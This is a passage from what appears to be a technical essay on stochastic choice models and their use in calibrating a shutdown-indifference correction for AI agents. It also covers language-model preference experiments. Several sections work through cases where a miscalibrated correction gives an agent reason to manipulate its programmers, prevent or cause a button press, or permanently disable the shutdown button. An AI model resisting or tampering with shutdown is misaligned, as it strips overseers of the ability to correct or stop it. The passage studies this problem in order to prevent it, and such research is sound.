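If Condorcet's agent draws a new ranking before each of the three questions, its answers form the cycle above with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Its answers are therefore cyclic one time in three, the highest rate possible for any random utility model with three options. The agent is also vulnerable to the money pump. If we ignore the small fee, it accepts each swap two times in three, even though every ranking it draws is transitive.

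How rational such an agent is depends on how well its rankings agree with one another. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) compares stochastic choice models by how rational they are and finds that a random utility model can be less rational than any other model unless its utility functions satisfy a consistency condition.

### Different distributions, identical choices

In the three-option example, the choice probabilities determined the probability of every ranking. With four options, they may not. In the standard counterexample, from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, one agent draws abcd or badc and another draws abdc or bacd, each with equal probability. Both agents pick a over b half the time and c over d half the time, and both always prefer a and b to c and d. They therefore have the same choice probabilities on every menu.

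The agents differ only in which preferences occur together. When they prefer a to b, the first agent also prefers c to d, while the second prefers d to c. An observer who could see two choices made with the same drawn ranking would soon tell the agents apart, but choice probabilities reflect only one choice per draw.

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show how much this can matter with an example in which voters rank four transport policies. A quarter have the ranking abcd, a quarter badc, three eighths abdc and one eighth bacd. The voters with the ranking abdc are suburban commuters, and a planner wants to know how many there are. Moving equal amounts of probability from abcd and badc to abdc and bacd, or back again, does not change the results of any poll, so even perfect polling on every menu shows only that suburban commuters make up between 1/4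 and 5/8 of voters.

Caradonna and Turansick prove that two distributions over rankings give the same choice probabilities on every menu if and only if a series of swaps turns one into the other. Each swap takes two rankings that have the same set of top k options, for some k, and exchanges the rest of their lists.

Turansick's earlier paper uses the network of sets to give an exact test for whether the distribution is unique. It is unique if and only if no two paths with positive flow reach a node by different steps and later separate. In Fishburn's example, two paths meet at {c,d} and then separate, and the flows don't determine which way in goes with which way out. Paths can't do this with three options or fewer, so the distribution is unique. With four or more, a distribution that gives every ranking some probability is never unique.

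Luce's model has the same problem. In this model, every option has a weight, and the agent picks each option with probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu. The data determine the relative weights, but Turansick shows that with four or more options, many distributions over rankings fit the same data.

One remedy is to rule out some rankings in advance. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, prove that with n options, a set of rankings can have identifiable probabilities only if it contains at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 of them. This limit quickly becomes a tiny fraction of the total:

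| Options | Possible rankings | Most that an identifiable set can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

A set of rankings under the limit may still not be identifiable, as with Fishburn's four rankings. Condorcet's three rankings are identifiable, and so are the equivalent sets for any number of options.

Another remedy is to put the options in some external order, such as cheapest to most expensive, and use it to restrict the agent's rankings. It must be possible to arrange the rankings in a sequence so that each pair of options switches places at most once, and only in the direction set by the external order. At most one distribution then fits the data, but which one can depend on the order chosen. Turansick shows that in Fishburn's example, the order a, b, c, d selects the mix of abcd and badc, while the order a, b, d, c selects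 the other mix. Caradonna and Turansick have a looser version of the rule that always selects exactly one distribution if the data fit the model at all. When they order the transport policies by cost, their rule puts suburban commuters at 5/8, the top of the possible range. Relying on an external order is reasonable if there is independent evidence for it, but the choice data do not provide any.

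### One correction for several utility functions

Suppose that an agent draws one of two utility functions with equal probability, as in a simple mixture model of a language model's choices. By the pro-work function, carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 6, so the indifference correction should be +4. By the pro-shutdown function, carrying on is worth 5 and shutting down is worth 7, so it should be −2. A designer who knows this might apply the average, +1:

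| Function drawn | Without a press | After a press, with +1 | Correction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-work | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Pro-shutdown | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The errors average zero, but the agent always acts on one drawn function rather than on the average. It has a reason to prevent a press whenever it draws the pro-work function, and to cause one whenever it draws the pro-shutdown function. In the earlier example, manipulation lowered the agent's utility by 0.1 and changed the probability of a press by 0.4. With an error of 3, that change is worth 1.2 to the agent, twelve times the utility lost by manipulating.

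The two kinds of manipulation need not cancel out over time either. If the agent permanently disables the button when it draws the pro-work function, it cannot press the button later when it draws the pro-shutdown function. If the agent draws a new function every day, the chance that it goes ten days without drawing the pro-work function is 1 in 1,024.

The two ideal corrections, +4 and −2, are 6 apart, so their midpoint is 3 from each, and no other single correction is better for both functions. Both errors could stay within the earlier tolerance of 0.25 only if the ideal corrections were within 0.5 of each other.

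A separate correction for each function would solve this, as long as the agent calculates the correction with the same function it then acts on. If it draws a new function in between, half the time it will apply +4 when it needs −2, or the reverse, and the error will be 6.

Fishburn's example adds a further difficulty, because choice probabilities do not always determine which values go together. Suppose the designers know that carrying on is worth 10 or 5 with equal probability, and that shutting down is worth 6 or 7 with equal probability, but do not know how these values are paired. If 10 goes with 6, the ideal corrections are +4 and −2. If 10 goes with 7, they are +3 and −1. The average correction is +1 in both cases, but it is wrong by 3 in the first and by 2 in the second.

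### Whether the units can be compared

These calculations put both utility functions on the same scale, but the agent's choices don't justify this. If we multiply every value in the pro-shutdown function by ten, carrying on is worth 50 and shutting down 70, and the agent behaves exactly as before whenever it draws this function. But the ideal correction for this function becomes −20, and the average of the two corrections moves from +1 to −8. Economists face the same problem when they try to add the utilities of different people.

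Choices among lotteries would fix the ratios of differences within each function, but not how large one function's differences are relative to the other's. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) explains that the choice probabilities determine a unique distribution over rankings if every function the agent draws ranks lotteries by expected utility. In Lin's version of the proof, every function assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. This convention for labeling preferences gives the same range to a function by which everything matters a great deal and one by which nothing matters much. Lin's outcomes are sums of money, so all the functions agree on which outcomes are best and worst. Functions that disagree about shutdown might not, since shutdown could be the worst outcome by one and the best by another.

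Changing a utility function's unit cannot change the sign of its ideal correction, which is positive if the agent prefers carrying on under that function and negative if it prefers shutting down. So if an agent draws some functions with positive ideal corrections and some with negative ones, any single correction will leave it with a reason to interfere with the button on some draws, whatever the units.

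## Fechnerian models: reading utility differences from choice frequencies

If an agent draws a new utility function for each choice, there may be no single correction that suits it. In a Fechnerian model, the agent has one utility function, and its choices vary because of noise. There is then one ideal correction, and designers can try to estimate its size from how often the agent picks each option.

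### One utility function plus noise

In a Fechnerian model,

P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)),

where the link function F turns a utility difference into a choice probability. F never falls as the difference grows. The agent has to pick one of the two options, so F(x) + F(−x) = 1 and F(0) = 1/2. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, give an equivalent description in which a random error distorts the agent's perception of the utility difference. The agent picks a if the distorted difference is above zero, and the shape of F comes from the distribution of the error.

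The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest version still in use, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Each option makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, and the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression. If S₁ and S₂ are the average strengths, then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, r is their correlation, and x₁₂ is the standard normal quantile of the observed choice frequency. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. In Case V, Thurstone's simplest version, this standard deviation is the same for every pair, so the model is Fechnerian with a normal link function.

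The main alternative is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Luce's model, in which each option has a weight, leads to this curve when the menu has two options. The agent picks a with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), and setting u = ln w turns this into the logistic formula. Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model and use it to rank players from the results of their games. Luce proved that when no choice is certain, the formula holds if and only if

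P(a,b) × P(b,c) × P(c,a) = P(a,c) × P(c,b) × P(b,a).

In other words, the agent is as likely to go round a cycle in one direction as in the other.

### From frequencies back to utilities

Under the logistic model, a utility difference equals the log-odds of the choice:

u(a) − u(b) = ln(P(a,b) / P(b,a)).

Suppose an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the logistic model, each utility difference is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, or about 1. Setting u(C) = 0 gives u(B) = 1 and u(A) = 2, so the model predicts that the agent will pick A over C with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The normal curve predicts 0.89. If the true figure were 0.75, the agent would still satisfy strong transitivity, but both models would be wrong.

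These utilities have sampling error. With 100 choices per pair, the 95% confidence interval for the utility difference between A and B runs from about 0.55 to 1.44.

The snack choices from earlier fail the test badly. The log-odds are 1.66 for KitKat over M&M's and 0.32 for M&M's over fruit snacks. These add up to 1.98, so people should choose KitKat over fruit snacks 88% of the time. They actually did so 61% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.45. The utility difference between KitKat and fruit snacks is therefore 1.98 when calculated through M&M's but 0.45 when calculated from the direct comparison.

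### Debreu's theorem

The logistic and normal models assume a particular curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities. Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives two conditions under which choice probabilities reveal utility differences without that assumption. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states them as follows.

The quadruple condition is that for any four options,

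P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) if and only if P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

Any model in which a larger utility difference always means a higher choice probability must satisfy this condition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

Solvability requires that there be no gaps between options. For any π strictly between 0 and 1, if P(a,b) ≥ π ≥ P(a,c), then some option e has P(a,e) = π.

When both conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so it gives the interval scale that an indifference correction requires.

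Together, the two conditions let us build a ruler for utility. We start with any option, find a second that the agent picks over it 60% of the time, find a third that the agent picks over the second 60% of the time, and so on. Solvability ensures that these options exist, as long as the utility scale extends far enough, and the quadruple condition ensures that all the steps are the same size. We can then measure any utility difference by counting steps, using 51% instead of 60% if we want smaller steps. Plotting the choice probabilities against the measured differences gives the link function.

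Strong transitivity cannot replace the quadruple condition here. In Ryan's counterexample, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and P(a,b) is ½(1 + u(a) − u(b)), limited to the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Suppose a, b and c have utilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.25. The agent picks a over b 55% of the time but picks each of them over c 75% of the time, so its choices against c don't show that a is better than b. This agent is Fechnerian in the broad sense, with a link function that is flat at both ends, and it satisfies the version of strong transitivity that allows ties.

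Solvability is not necessary. Ryan describes an agent that picks the better of two options more than 75% of the time, however close they are. Its choice probabilities therefore never lie between 50% and 75%, but they still depend only on utility differences. Without solvability, however, the quadruple condition is not sufficient, as the logician Dana Scott showed in 1964. The full set of conditions for a finite list of options involves longer and longer chains of comparisons. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) calls the finite case "especially problematic".

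Any practical test uses a finite list of options, which leaves the utilities much less certain than they are under Debreu's theorem. Suppose P(a,b) = 0.73, P(b,c) = 0.60 and P(a,c) = 0.80, and set u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1. If we assume only that larger utility differences mean higher probabilities, u(b) could be anything between 0 and 0.5. The logistic model gives 0.29, but that precision comes entirely from the assumed curve. Adding lotteries would provide options with intermediate utilities.

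### Weaker models

He and Natenzon order the models of two-option choice by generality. Each model in the table is a special case of those below it, assuming that no choice is certain in the first three.

| Model | P(a,b) | Transitivity it implies | What the probabilities reveal about u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))) | Strong | Differences, measured against the noise |
| Fechnerian, with F strictly rising | F(u(a) − u(b)) | Strong | Differences up to a unit, if there are no gaps between options |
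| Simple scalability | F(u(a), u(b)) | Strong | Order only |
| Moderate utility | F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b)), where d is a distance | Moderate | Order only |
| Weak utility | As above, but d need not satisfy the triangle inequality | Weak | Order only |

The converse also holds for the bottom three models in the table. If choice probabilities satisfy the form of transitivity listed for a model, that model fits them.

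Under simple scalability, P(a,b) rises with u(a) and falls with u(b), but it need not be a function of their difference. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of u then represents the same choice probabilities. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 could equally be 1, 4 and 9, which changes the ratio of the two steps from 1:1 to 3:5. So even an agent that satisfies strong transitivity perfectly may not have meaningful utility differences.

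### The unit of utility and the size of the noise

Choice frequencies determine only the ratio of a utility difference to the size of the noise. If we double every utility and also double the random error, the frequencies stay the same. An agent that picks A over B 73% of the time might therefore have a weak preference and little noise, or a strong preference and a lot of noise.

Choice frequencies show utility differences only relative to the size of the noise. This is enough for an indifference correction if the noise is the same in every choice, because the correction works in any unit and designers can use the noise itself as the unit. If the noise differs between choices, the correction can be the wrong size. Suppose carrying on is worth 4 more than shutting down, in units of the noise in questions about ordinary tasks, and the noise is twice as large in questions about shutdown. The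 difference estimated from the log-odds will then be 2, and a correction of that size will be only half the size needed to make the agent indifferent.

### How much depends on the curve

The logistic and normal curves have nearly the same shape in the middle but differ at the ends. The table gives the utility difference implied by various choice probabilities, as a multiple of the difference implied by a probability of 0.73.

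| Choice probability | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Suppose an agent picks carrying on over some reference option 99.9% of the time, and shutting down over the same reference option 73% of the time. Take the utility difference between shutting down and the reference option as one unit. The ideal correction, which is the utility difference between carrying on and shutting down, is then 5.9 units under the logistic curve and 4.0 under the normal. It would take more than a thousand direct choices between carrying on and shutting down to tell the curves apart, because the agent would pick carrying on 99.7% of the time under the logistic curve and 99.3% under the normal.

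With few options, the curve can even determine what kind of preferences the agent seems to have. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter give an example with three gambles: $25 for certain, a 50% chance of $40, and a 10% chance of $100. A risk-seeking person and a risk-averse person both rank the gambles in that order, and both have a larger utility gap between the bottom two than between the top two. The bottom gap is nine times the top one for the risk-seeking person, while the two gaps are almost equal for the risk-averse person. If we know only that a larger gap means a higher choice probability, we cannot tell from the order of the choice frequencies which person made the choices. Fitting a normal curve would produce a single estimate, perhaps with a narrow confidence interval, but the interval would not include the uncertainty about the curve.

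### Choices that are nearly certain

If an agent picks one option 20 times out of 20, the best-fitting utility difference is infinite. Unanimous choices give only a lower bound on the difference, however many there are. With 20 choices, the choice probability is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, so under the logistic model the difference is at least 1.8. Picking the same option 200 times out of 200 would raise the bound to 4.2, and each further tenfold increase in the number of choices adds about 2.3.

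The precision of a log-odds estimate depends on P(1 − P), which is 0.197 at a choice probability P of 0.73 and 0.001 at 0.999. It therefore takes about 200 times as many choices to measure the utility difference at 0.999 as precisely as the one at 0.73.

A better method is to go through intermediate options. Suppose two options are 7 log-odds units apart. If we use 700 choices to compare them directly, there is about an even chance that the agent will pick the better one every time. If we can find six options spaced evenly between them, we can use 100 choices for each of the seven steps and estimate the total difference with a standard error of about 0.6. This requires the steps to add up, as they do in a Fechnerian model but did not with the snacks.

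Some choices are certain even though the difference in utility is small. The child in the earlier story always picks the bicycle with a bell over the plain one, although a bell is not worth much. Ryan notes that Fechnerian models cannot explain this, and that experimenters often leave out pairs in which one option is plainly better in every way. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem with two utility functions. The first determines every choice the agent makes with certainty. The second applies only to options that tie on the first, and choices between those options follow the logistic curve. Differences in the second function have a definite size only within a group of tied options. In this model, if an agent always chooses carrying on over shutting down, there is no fact about how strongly it prefers carrying on.

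### Noise that depends on the pair

Debreu also devised a well-known objection to Luce's model, which economists usually retell with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. A blue bus is then introduced that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under Luce's model, the commuter would now drive a third of the time, but more plausibly they would still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses.

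The same problem arises with pairs, as in the example of the pony and the two bicycles. Whatever makes the commuter like or dislike buses on a given day affects both buses equally, so it cancels out when the commuter compares them. Even a small difference in price can then settle the choice.

Thurstone's formula allows for this through the correlation r. Suppose one option is better by 0.1 and both impressions have a standard deviation of 1. If the impressions are independent, the person picks the better option 53% of the time. This rises to 76% with a correlation of 0.99 and to 99% with a correlation of 0.999. The same utility difference can therefore produce almost any frequency from one half upwards.

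A difference in standard deviations has a similar effect. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, people prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often. But impressions of B vary more than impressions of A, and impressions of C vary more still, so the step from B to C is one and a half times as large as the step from A to B.

The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, covers all these cases by dividing the utility difference by a distance:

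P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b)).

The distance d(a,b) measures how different options a and b are, and so how hard they are to compare. It is the same in both directions, is zero only between an option and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c).

The model implies moderate transitivity because of this inequality. Suppose the agent favours a over b and b over c. The strength of its preference for a over c is the sum of the two utility differences divided by d(a,c). Since d(a,c) is at most d(a,b) + d(b,c), this strength is at least the same sum divided by d(a,b) + d(b,c). That quotient is a weighted average of the strengths of the other two preferences, so it is at least as large as the weaker one.

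A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option is a case of moderate utility. If the impressions are independent, the distance between two different options is d(a,b) = √(σₐ² + σ_b²). This satisfies the triangle inequality d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c), because the square of the left side is σₐ² + σ_c² and the square of the right side is at least σₐ² + 2σ_b² + σ_c². He and Natenzon show that the model is also a case of moderate utility when impressions are correlated, provided that no two are perfectly correlated, because the standard deviation of a difference always satisfies the triangle inequality.

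Such a model can still violate strong transitivity. Let a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The agent picks a over b 76% of the time, b over c 57% of the time and a over c 63% of the time. The first two percentages differ even though both pairs have a utility difference of 0.5.

Because the model is this flexible, the frequencies no longer determine the sizes of the utility differences. The snack data satisfy moderate transitivity, so the model fits them. If we keep the logistic curve, the triangle inequality implies that the utility difference between M&M's and fruit snacks is between 1.9 and 3.3 times the difference between KitKat and M&M's. The simple logistic model, applied to the same two pairs, makes this ratio only one fifth, because it treats the ease of comparing two chocolates as a large difference in value. If we do not assume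 a curve, the range of possible ratios is even wider.

Estimating the noise separately for each pair does not solve the problem, because there are too few choice frequencies. Ten options give 45 pairs, but Thurstone's full formula has 65 parameters: ten averages, ten standard deviations and 45 correlations. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone used a simpler version, Case III, which still allows the standard deviations to differ, and gave a criterion for choosing between it and Case V. One could also estimate the distances from the options' features. This looked promising in He and Natenzon's analysis of an experiment on female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The frogs chose call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84% and B over C in 69%. This implies that A is closer to C than B is, which matches the measured properties of the calls.

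Shutting down has little in common with most tasks, so it may be hard to compare with them. If so, the frequencies with which the agent chooses working or shutting down will be closer to 50% than the utility difference warrants. A designer who relies on a Fechnerian model will then underestimate that difference and make the correction too small.

### The utility index inside a language model

In a language model, we can inspect the scores that produce the choice frequencies. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, then follows the softmax rule, picking each token with probability proportional to e^(logit/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", the probability of "A" at a given temperature is exactly a logistic function of the difference between the two logits.

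*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this to treat the logits as a utility index, which anyone can read directly when a model's weights are public. This removes two of the difficulties above. The link function is known, and a single run of the model is enough to measure a logit difference of 7, which would otherwise take thousands of choices.

A logistic fit within a single prompt does not show that the language model has a utility function, because the softmax rule turns any set of scores into a logistic model. The test is whether an option keeps its utility from one prompt to the next, as Buchanan and Foster acknowledge.

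Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had to choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. A typical question offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time. Eleven of the twelve models were transitive in more than 95% of the tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was transitive in 86%.

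The strength of their preferences was much less stable. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label, and some picked it almost every time. Buchanan and Foster also swapped the order of the options for the seven models with public weights. These models never chose the same position in both orders when one portfolio was plainly better, but they did so in 14% of pairs that involved a trade-off and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally good.

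Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should not affect the odds between those two. It did in every model. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no effect, and the scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. But the scores measure the shift in log-odds, so they flatter models whose choices are noisy. Dividing by the number of logits that each model assigns to a unit of utility gives a different picture. (A unit is roughly one percentage point of expected return. The shifts are approximate, because the published scores are averages.)

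| Model | Score | Shift in log-odds | Logits per unit of utility | Shift in units of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.12 | 2.7 | 1.48 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.32 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.2 |

By this measure, the model with the best score is the worst of the three.

Even the conversion from utility to logits depended on the questions. Buchanan and Foster estimated it once from pairs selected for statistical efficiency, which tend to be far apart, and once from random pairs. In all seven models with public weights, the estimate was between 7% and 47% higher for the random pairs, probably because logits flatten out as differences grow and so understate large differences relative to small ones. Rewording the questions to present the portfolios in a compact format cut the smaller Llama model's estimated risk aversion by a factor of 60,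 but hardly changed Gemma 4's. Letting models reason before answering increased the bias towards one position in all four models tested, and reversed its direction in one of them.

These shifts cause errors in an indifference correction. Suppose designers use a two-option question to measure an agent's preference for carrying on over shutting down, and the agent later acts in a situation with a third, worse option that shifts the log-odds by 2.7, as in Gemma 4. The correction is then wrong by 2.7. In the earlier example, manipulation changed the probability of a press by 0.4, so it would be unattractive only if its drawbacks to the agent exceeded 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.1. Even if the correction were exact, an agent with logistic noise would still manipulate in a quarter of cases when manipulation was worse by 1.1. These figures come from choices between portfolios, and the shifts could be larger or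 smaller when shutdown is at stake.

Designers can average out the effect of position by asking every question in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster do for most of their estimates. This gives a better estimate of the average preference, but the agent still acts on one presentation at a time, so the correction will be too large in some situations and too small in others.

Training may bring a model's choices closer to a utility function. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model to follow one they chose, with additional training to reduce the effects of an option's position and of adding a worse option. On new portfolios, the chosen function explained more than 99% of the variation in the model's logit differences. In the version with almost no risk aversion, the shift from adding a worse option fell from about 4 units of utility to about 0.1. The utilities were precise because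 the researchers had specified them, and the options were a narrow set that two numbers fully describe.

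## Two utility scales: one from choice frequencies, one from lotteries

A Fechnerian model measures utility by how often an agent picks one option over another. The holiday example instead measured it by finding the lottery that the agent liked exactly as much as Bangkok. Each method can produce an interval scale, but the two scales need not agree. If they disagree, they imply different indifference corrections.

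### One agent with two scales

Suppose an agent is working on a project that can end in success, shutdown or failure. It picks success over shutdown 73% of the time, shutdown over failure 73% of the time, and success over failure 88% of the time. The logistic model fits these choices and puts shutdown halfway between failure and success.

The agent now chooses between shutdown and a gamble that yields success with probability p and failure otherwise. It picks the gamble exactly half the time when p is 0.8, less often when p is lower, and more often when p is higher. If we treat an even split as indifference, shutdown is 0.8 of the way from failure to success.

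The agent is not being inconsistent. Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2008, describes a class of agents for which

P(a,b) = K(h(V(a)) − h(V(b))).

V is expected utility, K is a link function, and h is any strictly increasing function. Dagsvik proves that choice probabilities have this form if and only if they satisfy Debreu's conditions and the majority preferences satisfy continuity and independence. We can infer V from the lotteries and h(V) from the choice frequencies. In the example, h must map 0, 0.8 and 1 to 0, 0.5 and 1. The figures below use h(V) = V³·¹, which does this.

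Put failure at 0 and success at 10 on both scales. Shutdown is then worth 8 on the lottery scale and 5 on the frequency scale. The correction is the value of carrying on minus the value of shutting down, and it depends on how likely the project is to succeed:

| Chance of success | Lottery scale | Frequency scale, averaging the outcomes | Frequency scale, comparing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
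| 90% | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | −1 | 2 | −1.7 |

The last two columns use the same scale in different ways. With a 90% chance of success, the average value of the outcomes is 9, which is 4 more than shutdown. But the agent picks this gamble over shutdown only 61% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2.2. At 70%, averaging on the frequency scale gives the gamble a higher value than shutdown, but the agent picks shutdown more often. A lottery's value on the frequency scale is therefore not the average of its outcomes' values. The correction formula takes averages, so it needs the lottery scale.

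The direct comparison gets the sign right but not the size. The size matters because a button press is a chance event. When the agent decides whether to manipulate its programmers, it chooses between lotteries over a press and no press, and it favors the one with the higher V. If the project is certain to succeed, a correction of 2 makes a press worth 8 + 2 = 10, the same as no press. A correction of 5 makes it worth 13, an error of 3, which is twelve times the tolerance in the earlier example.

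The frequency scale still helps predict how often the agent will act on an error. With this h, a small advantage in expected utility shifts the log-odds about four times as much near success as halfway down the lottery scale.

Designers also need choice frequencies to find the lottery scale, because a noisy agent has no sharp switching point. They look for the gamble that the agent picks half the time. Near that gamble, raising the chance of success by one percentage point makes this agent pick the gamble about one percentage point more often. The earlier tolerance of 0.25 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points in the chance of success, so locating the gamble within that tolerance with 95% confidence would take about 1,600 choices.

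### Axioms that make the scales agree

Blavatskyy (2008), in *Stochastic utility theorem*, gives conditions under which one scale does both jobs. The theorem states that P(a,b) is a non-decreasing function of the difference in expected utility if and only if the choice probabilities satisfy five axioms. Ryan notes that one of the five follows from the others. The remaining four are:

| Axiom | Requirement | The project agent |
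|---|---|---|
| Completeness | P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1 | Picks success over shutdown 73% of the time and shutdown 27% |
| Strong transitivity, allowing ties | If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are at least 1/2, P(a,c) is at least the larger of them | Picks success over failure 88% of the time, which is above 73% |
| Continuity | As a lottery gradually improves, its choice probability cannot jump across 1/2 | Picks the gamble exactly half the time at p = 0.8 |
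| Common consequence independence | If both options include the same third lottery in the same proportion, changing the third lottery does not affect the choice probability | Violates this |

The violation appears when a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice counts. On heads, the agent gets whichever it picked, success or shutdown; on tails, it gets a fixed outcome. The agent picks success 64% of the time when the fixed outcome is success, but only 53% of the time when the fixed outcome is failure. Common consequence independence requires these percentages to be equal.

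The axiom aligns the scales by putting a 50–50 gamble halfway between its outcomes. Compare success with a coin toss between success and failure. Both options contain a half chance of success, so the axiom lets us replace that shared half with failure. The first option becomes the coin toss, and the second becomes certain failure. Therefore

P(success, coin toss) = P(coin toss, failure).

The coin toss is now halfway between success and failure on the frequency scale, as it already was on the lottery scale. Repeating the argument with smaller intervals shows that the scales agree at the quarters, eighths and so on, until they agree everywhere. For the project agent, the two probabilities are 85% and 56%.

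Ryan calls the general version of this equation stochastic symmetry. It requires that, for any a and b, the agent pick a over a mixture of a and b as often as it picks, over b, the mixture with the proportions reversed. Ryan splits common consequence independence into stochastic symmetry and a second condition, weak independence, which concerns only majority preferences. If the agent usually picks a over b when each comes with a half chance of c, weak independence requires that it also usually pick a over a 50–50 mixture of a and b, and that mixture over b. The project agent satisfies this condition. Ryan proves that if a model of noisy choice already uses expected utility, its choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected utility if and only if stochastic symmetry holds. Designers who want to calculate a correction from frequencies should therefore test stochastic symmetry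 first.

Dagsvik derives a similar model from different assumptions. The link function must be continuous and strictly increasing, and the main axiom is strong independence. If the agent picks a over b at least as often as c over d, this must still hold when all four options are mixed with the same lottery in the same proportion. The project agent violates this axiom too. It picks success over shutdown as often as shutdown over failure, but when each option is mixed half and half with success, the frequencies become 64% and 77%. Dagsvik proves that strong independence implies that h is a straight line, so the scales agree.

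Ryan derives both models from one set of axioms: completeness, continuity, weak independence and stochastic symmetry. Adding strong transitivity with ties allowed gives Blavatskyy's model, while adding the stricter form of strong transitivity and Debreu's solvability condition gives Dagsvik's. Dagsvik (2015) had already compared the two models and shown that some of their axioms are equivalent. According to Ryan, that comparison starts from a shared core of axioms and gets Dagsvik's model by adding Blavatskyy's independence axiom, and Blavatskyy's model by adding Dagsvik's independence axiom. Ryan finds this puzzling because the models differ in the smoothness and strictness of the link function, not in how they treat mixtures.

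### The evidence against these axioms

Completeness holds in most experiments because participants have to pick something. The snack choices violate strong transitivity. The evidence against common consequence independence comes from experiments like Allais's. In the ticket example, tickets 35–100 pay the same under both options, so the axiom implies that changing that payment does not affect how often people choose the option with the $2,500 prize. But many people switch to that option when those tickets pay nothing.

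A curved h can explain part of this shift, and Dagsvik counts that in the model's favor. But it can't explain a reversed majority, because an agent of this type picks the lottery with the higher expected utility more than half the time. Such a reversal would also violate weak independence.

Ryan reports that data from an experiment by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden "firmly reject" common consequence independence. The fault could lie with expected utility or with the assumption about noise. Loomes and Sugden blame expected utility, while the economist John Hey suspects that researchers have specified the noise badly. Ryan's split offers a way to test this, because expected utility is at fault if people violate common consequence independence but satisfy stochastic symmetry. Both conditions are equations between choice probabilities, so they still hold on average if researchers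 pool the answers of people with different tastes. Many other conditions on choice probabilities can fail after pooling even if each person satisfies them.

Dominated lotteries are a further problem. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 90% chance of success dominates an 88% chance. If frequencies depended only on expected utility, with success and failure still two log-odds units apart, the agent would pick the 88% gamble 49% of the time. People rarely make such mistakes. In an experiment by Hey, cited in *Stronger Utility* (Blavatskyy 2011), participants picked the dominated lottery in only 24 of 1,590 choices, or 1.5%. The problem is worse for Dagsvik's model, because its link function must be strictly increasing, so no choice can be certain except one between the most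 extreme options.

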